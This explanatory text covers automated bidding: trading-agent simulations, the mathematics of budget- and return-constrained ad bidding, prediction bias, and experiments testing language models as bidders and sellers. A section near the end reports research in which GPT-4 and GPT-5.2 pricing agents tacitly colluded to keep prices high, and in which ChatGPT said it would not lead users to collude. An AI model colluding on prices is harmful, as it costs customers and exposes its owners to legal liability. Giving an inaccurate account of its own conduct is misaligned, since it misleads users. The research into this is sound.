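Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, then simulated more than a million market sessions with 16 buyers and 16 sellers, covering every possible mix of four strategies. The table shows average profits as a percentage of equilibrium profit. One set of tests included ZIP, and the other replaced it with random traders.

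| Market | AA, with ZIP | GDX, with ZIP | AA, with random traders | GDX, with random traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable price, orders issued together | 99.7 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Stable price, orders arriving gradually | 99.0 | 99.9 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Changing equilibrium price | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.1 | 89.8 |

GDX was usually ahead, and its lead was largest when the equilibrium price kept changing. AA was designed for markets like Smith's, where that price stays constant for long periods.

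These averages give every mix of traders equal weight, but in real markets some mixes are more common than others. A designer who has some idea of which rivals an agent will meet should test it against that mix. The simulator also gave each program unlimited time to compute its decisions. GDX needed about 78 microseconds per decision and AA about 6, so in a real market AA could act several times while GDX was still calculating. *Which Trading Agent is Best?* (2020) reports that the ranking changed when the traders ran in parallel and computing time counted.

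The results of software traders that learn from experience depend on where they trained. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated neighbors trading electricity in repeated double auctions. One agent learned by trial and error which prices earned the most, but its performance dropped sharply in a market different from the one it had trained in. An agent based on a language model, which needed no training period, kept earning more there.

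Language models did worse than people in Smith's original market. Struski and colleagues filled all 22 places with copies of one model and ran each market ten times. Each round had up to 300 turns, and in each turn one randomly chosen trader could make an offer. The table shows the fifth and last round.

| Traders | Trades (6 in equilibrium) | Typical distance of prices from equilibrium | Efficiency |
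|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |

The models mostly improved on the best offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely accepted a price until the spread had almost closed. At that pace, closing a $1 spread takes 100 of the 300 turns, so rounds ended before all the profitable trades had been made. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have helped.

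Bidding one cent better than the current best price can be a good strategy. Snashall and Cliff describe earlier simulations in which a program that did only this routinely earned more than AA. Some of its rivals in those simulations made larger moves, whereas almost none of the traders did in a market made up entirely of GPT-5.4.

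## Automated bidding for online advertising

Online advertising is the largest use of automated bidders. Each auction is simple, with one ad slot and sealed bids. But an advertiser cares about the total result of a campaign that may involve millions of auctions, and this changes the best bid in each one.

### What the advertiser hands over

When someone opens a web page with room for an ad, the browser sends a request to an ad exchange, an online marketplace for ad slots. The exchange asks for bids from demand-side platforms, companies that bid on behalf of advertisers, and the winner's ad appears on the page within milliseconds. Each showing of an ad, called an impression, has its own auction. Hundreds of billions of these auctions take place each day, according to *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021).

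Nobody could choose so many bids by hand. In *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) survey research on what they call autobidding and describe what advertisers provide instead of bids:

- a budget, such as $500 a day, which the program should turn into as many clicks as possible
- a target cost per acquisition, such as an average of at most $20 for each sale
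- a target return on ad spend, such as at least $4 of sales for every $1 spent.

A bidding program predicts how likely the user is to click or buy and uses the prediction to calculate the impression's value. If a sale is worth $50 and the user has a 0.2 percent chance of buying, the impression is worth 10 cents. The program then converts this value into a bid.

Auction theory usually assumes that a bidder wants the largest profit, but an advertiser with a target return often wants as much value as possible while meeting the target. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for this. Companies often fix their advertising budgets in advance, they can easily check whether a platform met a target, and they rarely know what a click is worth to them.

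### The move to first-price auctions

Ad exchanges traditionally used second-price auctions. Publishers (website owners) often saw a large gap between the two highest bids, sometimes as much as 70 percent, and looked for ways to capture some of it. Some began using software that adjusted their minimum prices in real time. Advertisers suspected that sellers were cheating by setting the minimum just below the highest bid after seeing it, which makes it unsafe to bid one's true value. First-price auctions removed this suspicion, and Google announced in March 2019 that its exchange would switch to them.

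Bidding programs then had to shade their bids. Friedman's method is the natural way to do this, since a program that takes part in millions of auctions has plenty of data for estimating *F(b)*, the probability that a bid of *b* wins.

How fast a bidding program learns depends on what the exchange reveals. Aggarwal and colleagues report that if the program receives the highest rival bid after every auction, its regret can grow with only the square root of the number of auctions. If it receives only its own results, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the two-thirds power of that number. Over a million auctions, ignoring constants, that is the difference between a regret of 1,000 and one of 10,000.

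### What happened to prices

Goke and colleagues studied an exchange run by Xandr, where four groups of publishers switched to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2020. They compared the average price per sold impression at these publishers with the average at publishers that had not switched. In a second comparison, they gave more weight to the non-switching publishers whose earlier prices had moved similarly to those of the publishers that switched.

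| Publishers that switched | Price jump, simple comparison | Price jump, weighted comparison | Later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global company, 2017 | 73% | 43% | Still higher after about two months |
| European company A, country X, 2019 | 34% | 25% | Mostly back down after about 10 weeks |
| European company B, 2020 | 41% | 25% | Mostly back down by week 15 |
| European company A, country Y, 2020 | 63% | Not significant | Too noisy to tell |

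After publishers switched to first-price auctions, the average price usually jumped and then drifted back toward its old level. This pattern is consistent with bidders who at first bid close to their values and then learned to shade. Had they played equilibrium strategies, they would have shaded correctly from the first day, since publishers had told the demand-side platforms about the switch and every bid request stated the auction type. The average price would then have moved to its new level at once and stayed there. The return toward the old price resembles what revenue equivalence predicts, although the theorem's conditions, such as identical bidders, do not hold in this market.

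Some bidders learned faster than others. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers that used the exchange's own bidding program than for the rest. Goke and colleagues also cite Alcobendas and Zeithammer's study of individual bids at one publisher, which found that bids for about half of the ads analyzed were still shaded too little three months after a switch.

The Xandr evidence is indirect because the data contain daily totals instead of individual bids. Prices could also rise if advertisers spent fixed budgets on fewer impressions. But impression sales fell in only one of the four groups, company A in country X, and total spending fell there too, so fixed budgets can't be the whole explanation. A seller that looked only at the first month would have overestimated the gain from switching.

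### Bidding with a budget

Suppose a program can bid on five impressions in second-price auctions. The table gives each impression's value to the advertiser and the highest rival bid for it, in cents.

| Impression | Value | Highest rival bid | Value per cent spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| E | 8 | 12 | 0.7 |

Without a budget, a profit-maximizing program bids its values, wins impressions A to D for 20 cents and makes a profit of 17 cents. If it has only 15 cents, it should buy A, B and C, for a profit of 16 cents. A program that bids its full values until the money runs out may do worse. If the impressions arrive in the order D, C, A, B, it spends its whole budget on the first three and makes only 12 cents.

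To find the rule, let *α* be the extra profit that one more cent of budget would bring. An impression with price *p* then costs the advertiser *p* in money and *αp* in lost opportunities elsewhere. It is worth buying if *v* is at least (1 + *α*) × *p*. In a second-price auction, the program wins exactly those impressions by bidding

*b* = *v*/(1 + *α*)

The same multiplier *α* applies to every impression, and it is zero if the budget never runs out. In the example, any *α* between 0.2 and 0.5 works. With *α* at 0.25, the program bids 9.6, 8, 7.2, 4.8 and 6.4, and wins A, B and C.

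Under first-price rules the program also has to shade. Its objective is the average profit minus *α* times the average payment:

(*v* − *b*) × *F(b)* − *α* × *b* × *F(b)* = (1 + *α*) × (*v*/(1 + *α*) − *b*) × *F(b)*

This is Friedman's formula with *v*/(1 + *α*) in place of the value. With a value of 10 cents and *α* at 0.25, the program treats the impression as worth 8 cents. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 cents, it bids 4 cents. The program can therefore adjust the value for the budget first and then shade the bid.

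### Bidding for a target return

Now suppose that the advertiser wants the greatest total value, as long as each cent spent brings at least *τ* cents of value on average. Let *λ* be the extra value the program could obtain if the target were slightly looser. Buying an impression adds *v* to the total and changes the room left under the target by *v* − *τp*, so it is worth buying if *v* + *λ*(*v* − *τp*) is at least zero. In a second-price auction, the best bid is therefore

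*b* = *v* × (1 + *λ*)/(*λτ*)

If the advertiser only wants to break even, *τ* is 1 and the program bids more than each impression's value. The table applies both rules to the five impressions.

| Goal | Bid as a multiple of value | Impressions won | Total value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profit | 1.0 | A, B, C, D | 37 | 20 |
| Most profit, budget of 15 | 0.8 | A, B, C | 31 | 15 |
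| Most value, return of at least 1 | 1.6 | All five | 45 | 32 |
| Most value, return of at least 2 | 0.7 | A, B, C | 31 | 15 |

The break-even advertiser pays 12 cents for impression E, which is worth 8. A profit-maximizer would never do this, but the proof that bidding above one's value is a mistake assumes that the bidder values the money it keeps. This advertiser values the 17 cents of surplus from the other impressions only as a way to buy more impressions, so it is willing to use some of it to overpay for E.

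The same reasoning applies to stricter targets. Under the best rule for a target of 2, the advertiser buys impression C, which returns only 1.5, because the high return on A makes up for it. Bidding half of each value would ensure that every purchase met the target by itself, but the advertiser would then miss C.

*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proved that rules of this kind are close to optimal for any mix of budgets and return targets. A program that follows them comes within two impressions per constraint of the best possible total. It may break each constraint by a similar amount, which hardly matters in a large campaign. The result holds only in auctions where a profit-maximizer should bid its value.

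### Adjusting the multiplier during the campaign

A program can't calculate *α* in advance, because it doesn't know which impressions will appear or what they will cost. It can instead start with a guess and correct it after every auction:

new *α* = max(*α* + *η* × (amount paid − budget per auction), 0)

Here *η* is a small step size, and the amount paid is zero if the program loses. Overspending raises *α* and lowers later bids, while underspending does the reverse.

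Suppose the program has 25 cents for five second-price auctions, or 5 cents each, and uses a step size of 0.05.

| Auction | Value | *α* before | Bid | Highest rival bid | Paid | *α* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 9 | 9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 8 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.35 | 7.4 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 6 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.15 | 6.96 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

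The program spends 23 cents and earns 12. If it had bid its full values, it would have won the first three auctions, run out of money and earned 9. Real campaigns involve far more auctions and use much smaller steps. Balseiro and Gur proved that if values and prices come from an unchanging distribution, this method's regret grows only with the square root of the number of auctions.

A program with a return target adjusts *λ* in the same way, raising it when purchases bring less than the target. A program with both a budget and a return target has to combine the two adjustments. Aggarwal and colleagues report that running two separate correction systems one after the other can perform badly and break the constraints, but that a small amount of coordination works nearly as well as full coordination.

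These results treat the rest of the market as given. When every bidder adjusts its multiplier, each one changes the prices the others face, and the bids may never settle. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a market of such programs, all with return targets, can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different bids later. If the bidders adjust in large steps, two bidders and two items are enough. For very small steps, they had to build an elaborate market that imitates an electronic circuit known for chaos, so it is unclear how often real markets behave this way. The result is still a reason to test an agent against rivals that are also adjusting, not only against recorded prices.

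### How much value the market can lose

If every advertiser seeks value instead of profit, slots can go to the wrong bidders. In an example from Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, scaled here to cents, two advertisers only need to break even on average.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 11 | 90 |
| Value to Ben | 100 | 0 |

The total value is highest, at 190, when Ben gets slot 1 and Ann gets slot 2, which happens if both bid their values. But Ann gets slot 2 for free, so she has 90 cents of surplus to spend on slot 1. She bids 121 for it, 11 times her value. Ben bids 100.5, just over his value, and can't outbid her without missing his target. Ann wins both slots and pays 100.5 for a total value of 101, so she meets her target. This is 53 percent of the possible value, and the share falls toward half with more extreme numbers.

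In equilibrium, the total value that advertisers receive is at least half the best possible. Suppose all advertisers need to break even. *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022) notes that none of them can gain by bidding less than their value. So if a slot doesn't go to the advertiser who values it most, the winner pays at least what it was worth to that advertiser. The value lost on misplaced slots is therefore at most the total amount that advertisers pay, which is at most the total value they receive because they all break even.

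Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta also proved the bound for budgets and other constraints. With budgets, they measured efficiency by liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to the most the advertiser could be made to pay. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same bound for two kinds of auction that sell several ad positions at once.

Later researchers have looked for auctions with better guarantees. The table shows some of their results for advertisers with return targets, mostly from the 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues.

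| Auction | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% |
| Second-price, sometimes awarding the slot to the runner-up, two bidders | About 53% |
| First-price with a similar random element, two bidders | About 56% |
| Second-price, with each bid raised by the advertiser's true value when ranking | 67% |
| Second-price, with minimum prices and such bonuses based on estimates within 20% of true values | 90% |

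Randomization helps because an advertiser like Ann can no longer be sure of winning a slot by a narrow margin, but *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) notes that the gain disappears when there are many bidders. The larger improvements require the auctioneer to know roughly what slots are worth to advertisers, which a platform may know if it makes the predictions itself.

First-price auctions are fully efficient if every advertiser has only a return target and multiplies all its values by the same number. Under this rule, Ann could not use a multiplier above 1 in the example, because she would pay more than her value for everything she won. But she has a reason to break the rule by bidding almost nothing for slot 2 and just over 100 for slot 1, which brings back the inefficient result. The guarantee for first-price auctions with unrestricted bids is again one half.

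Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that finding a good equilibrium in second-price auctions is NP-hard when several exist. The problem is intractable in the worst case even if the equilibrium only has to be slightly better than the guarantee of half the optimal welfare, so a platform may be unable to steer its advertisers toward a good one.

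Other guarantees don't depend on bids settling into an equilibrium. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) presents a learning algorithm that achieves at least half of the best liquid welfare, on average, when all bidders use it. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) shows that when profit-maximizing bidders with budgets use no-regret learning, they are guaranteed a share of the best liquid welfare in the long run. The share is 50 percent in second-price auctions for separate slots, about 46 percent under first-price rules, and about 39 percent in the auctions search engines have traditionally used for ranked ad positions. The first and last figures assume that bidders do not bid too far above their values. All these percentages are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to typical losses.

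### When noisy predictions set the bids

So far the program has known what each impression is worth, but in practice it has to predict the value, and prediction errors affect which ads it picks. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two ads that each have a true click rate of 50 percent. The model predicts either 40 or 60 percent for each ad, independently and with equal probability, so it is right on average. The program chooses the ad with the higher prediction, which is 60 percent three times out of four and therefore averages 55 percent. If a click is worth $1, the program values the slot at 55 cents on average when it is worth 50.

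When a bidding program chooses the ad with the highest predicted value, it tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. This bias resembles the winner's curse, but it arises before any rival bids. The auction can then add to it, because the program wins more often when its prediction is too high. The prediction model also learns mostly from ads that won in the past, so it has little data on the many others it has to evaluate. The problem is worse for conversions than for clicks, because conversions are rarer and so harder to predict.

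On a large set of real advertising data, Fan and colleagues found that predictions for the selected ads were consistently more than 3 percent off. They correct this by pulling every score toward the average. To decide how far, they train the model several times with different random starting points and measure how much its scores vary between runs. If this noise accounts for a quarter of the total variance in scores, they pull each score a quarter of the way to the average. The ads stay in the same order, so the program picks the same ads but bids less for them.

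Suzumura and Abe (2022), in *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising*, measured selection bias in a four-week test with real users at Yahoo Japan. They showed randomly chosen ads to a small share of users and compared them with ads that had won an auction. When they predicted click rates from each ad's own record, the ratio of predicted to actual clicks was 25 percent higher for the winners. With a machine learning model trained on all the ads together, it was 16 percent higher. The model also gave advertisers about 4 percent more value, measured by their bids, but they paid about 6 percent more.

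In Yahoo Japan's auction, advertisers pay only for clicks, and the price per click is

(runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted click rate)/(winner's predicted click rate)

An inflated click-rate prediction for the winning ad lowers the price its advertiser pays per click. Suzumura and Abe simulated two ads with equal bids and equal true click rates of 5 percent, each with a record of 5,000 showings. The average price per click was 6.6 percent too low, and with 20,000 showings it was 3.4 percent too low. An overestimate costs the seller money when advertisers pay per click, and the bidder when a bidding program pays for each impression.

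The direction of the error also depends on how the platform learns. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) compares two learning rules for the predictions that rank ads. Under both, the overestimate for winning ads faded over time. But one rule is designed to overestimate ads it has tested little, so the losing ads' scores stayed too high and pushed up prices.

A program that adjusts its multiplier according to actual sales will correct for an overestimate that is the same on every impression, but not for one that varies, because it will keep buying too many of the impressions it overrates most.

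### Programs that learn to bid low

When the same bidding programs compete repeatedly, they may learn to keep prices down without any agreement between their owners. Whether they do depends on the auction rule, the learning algorithm and the information the exchange provides.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated repeated auctions between programs that use Q-learning. Each program keeps a running estimate of what each possible bid earns. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates only the estimate for the bid it made. The programs learned to bid well below their values under first-price rules but not under second-price rules. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, bidders who have the same value and know each other's values would bid close to that value.

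Suppose two programs each value a slot at 100 and both bid 80, and then one of them tries a bid of 10. In a first-price auction, the other can now win with a bid of 20, and once it discovers this, it lowers its bid too. The programs may gradually outbid each other again, but another experiment can lower the bids again. In a second-price auction, the program that bids 80 already pays only 10, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

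Competition increased when the simulated exchange reported to each program the lowest bid that would have won, as Google began to do when it switched to first-price auctions. A program can use this information to calculate what every bid would have earned, so it quickly learns that it could have beaten a low rival by bidding slightly more. The information also helps programs learn faster how much to shade their bids, so providing it helps bidders but makes it harder for them to keep prices low.

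Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that owners of no-regret learning programs should give them their true values in first-price auctions, but can gain by giving them false values in second-price auctions. A program that keeps losing a second-price auction earns zero from every losing bid, so its bids need not settle at its true value, and the winner can end up paying less than the second-highest value. The second-price rule, which is safest for a bidder who simply bids its value, is therefore not the safest for one that learns by trial and error.

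Ipsen and Skoulakis summarize earlier findings that if the bids of no-regret learners settle in first-price auctions, they settle near the second-highest value. Researchers have proved that bids settle under certain learning rules, or if all bidders begin with a period of experimentation. The revenue guarantee for learners with no swap regret does not require bids to settle, but the number of rounds it needs could be a problem. With 100 possible bids and a tolerance of 1 percent of the bid range, the general guarantee needs around 100 trillion rounds, ignoring constants. If two bidders both use one of the fastest known algorithms, the number falls to around 2 million. Experiments suggest that fewer rounds are needed in practice.

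These simulations and proofs mostly involve a few bidders who compete repeatedly with the same values. In a real exchange, values and rivals change from one impression to the next, which probably makes it harder for programs to settle on low bids. Evidence from Xandr suggests that bids were too high in the first weeks after most of the switches.

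## Language models as bidders

Unlike most of the agents described so far, a large language model has no built-in auction strategy. But it is trained on vast amounts of text, including auction theory, and an owner can describe a sale in ordinary words and ask it for a bid. Single-item auctions are a strict test of what it has learned, because theory gives the right bid to compare with.

### How people bid when values are private

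Researchers usually compare language models with people as well as with theory. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collects the main results from laboratory auctions.

In second-price auctions, people tend to bid above their value, even though bidding exactly that value is a dominant strategy. In a five-bidder experiment that Kagel and Levin published in 1993, 67% of bids were above value, 27% at value and 6% below. The mistake is hard to notice because it costs the winner money only when the second-highest bid is also above the winner's value. In first-price auctions, people shade their bids less than they would in the risk-neutral equilibrium.

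People do better when the price rises on a clock and they only have to say whether they are still in. In Li's 2017 experiment, about half of the participants' choices followed the dominant strategy in a sealed second-price auction, and about two-thirds did in a clock auction. Li argues that the clock makes the right choice obvious. Suppose a bidder with a value of 40 faces a price of 30. Leaving earns nothing, and staying until 40 can't lose money. In the sealed auction, a bid of 40 might earn nothing, while a bid of 30 might earn almost 40 if the others bid very little. The bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids to see that 40 is never worse.

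### Five models in seven auctions

Shah and colleagues ran similar auctions with five language models: three large models that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), one that reasons at length first (GPT-5-mini), and one small model (Llama-3-8B). Companies now offer newer models than these. In each auction, three copies of one model bid against one another. Each copy received the rules, its value for the item and an instruction to maximize its expected profit, then wrote a short plan and a bid.

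The researchers measured the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. If recommended bids average $20 and actual bids differ from them by $2 on average, the error is 10 percent. Published experiments with people rarely include individual bids, so the researchers simulated people who bid near, above or below equilibrium in the proportions the experiments reported. The table shows the September 2026 results, with a dash where a model produced fewer than ten usable bids.

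| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.08 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, correlated private values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, exits visible | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
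| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

The three large models without extended reasoning did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones, as people do. In second-price auctions with independent private values, Claude mostly bid too high, as people do, but 81% of GPT-4o's wrong bids and all of Gemini's were below value.

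The human column is a rough guide because its private-value figures for first-price auctions come from groups of five, while the models bid in groups of three. A bidder that bids its full value is 25 percent above equilibrium with four rivals and 50 percent above it with two, so similar percentages can reflect different behavior. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared other models with people in nine experiments, including one on first-price auctions. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of people's answers. A designer could use them to guess which of two auction formats people will find harder, but not to forecast human bids.

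GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in sealed-bid auctions with private values. In clock auctions, it stated the right strategy but never finished answering yes or no at each price, so it had no recorded bids and would have lost a real auction.

### When the value is uncertain

GPT-5-mini's error was 0.08 percent in first-price auctions with private values and 30 percent with a common value. The scales differ, so the two errors cannot be compared exactly, but 30 percent is clearly large. With a common value, all five models were further from theory under first-price rules than under second-price rules. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a stronger winner's curse, the pattern found in people.

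They report winners' profits only for GPT-4o.

| Bidders | Average profit, first-price | Winners who made money | Average profit, second-price | Winners who made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

GPT-4o lost more as the number of rivals grew, as Kagel and Levin's participants did when they moved to larger groups.

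It is less clear that the models failed because they ignored what winning reveals. According to the published settings, the item was worth between 20 and 29, and signals could be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. A signal of 35 is equally likely under every possible value, so a bidder who knows the range should expect the item to be worth 24.5. Learning that two rivals both had lower signals reduces this estimate only to about 24.1, so most of the correction comes from remembering the range. Judging from the average loss, GPT-4o's winning copies paid about 30 in first-price auctions with seven bidders, more than the item could be worth. An experiment with a wide range of values and smaller errors would better test whether a model can condition on winning.

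### One plan for every rule

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied the plans that language models write before bidding. In sealed second-price auctions, the most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o made much the same bids under three different rules, including a third-price auction. In that auction the winner pays the third-highest bid, so bidders should bid above their value.

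| Rule | Equilibrium bid with three bidders, as a share of value | GPT-4o's average bid |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 67% | 82% |
| Second-price | 100% | 88% |
| Third-price | 200% | 88% |

The researchers then tried twenty changes to how they explained the second-price auction to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Values ranged from $0 to $49. The table shows the average distance between bid and value for some of these changes.

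| Addition to the instructions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Lay out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Say that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Ask for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Ask what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tell the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two additions, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main comparisons, helped, but their effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for all twenty comparisons. Asking about rivals hurt performance, presumably because a bidder in a second-price auction doesn't need that information.

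The plans were a poor guide to which prompt changes improved the bids. When the researchers explained that the bid does not set the price, bids improved, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. When they asked for the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2% to 43%, but bids hardly changed. Designers should therefore judge a prompt by the bids it produces.

In Shah and colleagues' tests, describing a sealed bid as the price at which to leave an imaginary clock auction had mixed results. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent. Replacing the sealed bid with a real clock auction was more reliable, bringing the average bid closer to value for all four models. Gemma's average bid went from $5.30 below value to $0.30 below.

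Closing rules also affected when the models bid. Shah and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o bid through an eBay-style proxy over ten periods. With a fixed close, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, this happened in 2 of 30. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed close, than on Amazon, which extended its auctions after late bids, but GPT-4o may have read about sniping on eBay.

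### Newer models and reworded rules

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions. With the standard description, the models' bids differed from their values by $0.03 on average. Many of their plans contained a formal proof that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

The researchers then described the same auction differently, telling each bidder that the other bids set a "price to win". GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their values, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. In 145 of its plans, most of them written in response to this description, Claude mistook the auction for a first-price auction, correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, and bid two-thirds of its value.

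A near-perfect score may also reflect a memorized formula. Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions with private values always used evenly spread values, for which the textbook answer with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. If high values were more common, so that the chance of a value below *v* was (*v*/100)², the equilibrium bid would be four-fifths of one's value. A bidder with a value of 60 who still bid 40 would then earn 1.25 on average against equilibrium rivals, while a bid of 48 would earn 1.56. Changing the distribution would test whether GPT-5-mini can derive the bid or only recall it.

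### Markets with many sales

Theory gives no formula for the best bid in most markets with several goods and budgets, so researchers can only compare agents with one another or with a benchmark calculated in hindsight. *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents AucArena, where language models with limited budgets compete for a series of items. *Shachi* (2025) describes the standard contest as three agents bidding for ten items in open ascending auctions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 could manage a budget and keep to a goal, though simpler methods sometimes beat it.

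In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eleven more recent models as sellers. In each of about 79 rounds, the model offered a product and a price to each of 24 customers without being told their preferences. Three simple programs made competing offers, and each customer took the offer that suited it best. Losing sellers saw the winning offer but not how close they had come. The table shows some of the results.

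| Seller | Total profit | Sales won | Profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, very high effort | $2,976 | 68% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | $2,614 | 78% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, very high effort | $1,492 | 65% | $1.26 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66% | $1.17 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | $941 | 62% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36% | $0.40 |

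Thompson sampling is a standard learning rule that uses no language model and tries each option in proportion to how likely it currently seems to be the best. It outearned 9 of the 21 language model versions tested. The best language model earned less than a third of what a seller could have made in hindsight, knowing every customer's preferences and every rival offer. No real seller could reach that benchmark.

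Profit depended more on the margin per sale than on the number of sales. More reasoning made models lose fewer winnable sales but also charge less than they could have, which is the seller's version of shading a bid too little. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed their preferences without notice. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned fastest before the change, were among the slowest to adjust.

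### Models that keep prices high

Simple learning programs can end up bidding low without any agreement between their owners, and language models can do something similar without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The researchers instructed the copies to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

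Prices settled above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. One version said that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Another only repeated that profit mattered most, and it led to higher prices, with combined profits close to a monopolist's. The economists then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This led the agents to set higher prices, so trying to avoid a price war was at least part of the reason prices were high.

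In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 also kept prices high. They found similar results in repeated first-price auctions, where colluding means bidding low. An agent's owner may not realize that it is colluding. When the economists asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it said no. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

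### Should the model bid or call a solver?

In a second-price auction with private values, one line of code can submit the owner's value, so a language model can only add errors. In a first-price auction with good records, a program can apply Friedman's formula. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether six small reasoning models could do this calculation. Each model saw a private value, five or seven possible bids, and the estimated chance that each bid would win, and only had to find the bid with the highest average profit.

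When the researchers cut off the reasoning after 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), the models closed 42% to 85% of the gap between bidding without reasoning and using a calculator. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for at most about 5% of the loss in five of the six models. More often, a model calculated that one bid was best and then chose another, usually a higher one. In one case, a model found that bid A was the most profitable, ran out of tokens while checking bid E, and answered C, the highest bid on the list.

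With up to 4,096 tokens, the five models tested recovered 91% to 100% of the gap. For four of them, the extra reasoning cost about half a cent to one cent per decision. That is cheap for an expensive item or a whole advertising campaign but too much for a single ad impression worth a few cents.

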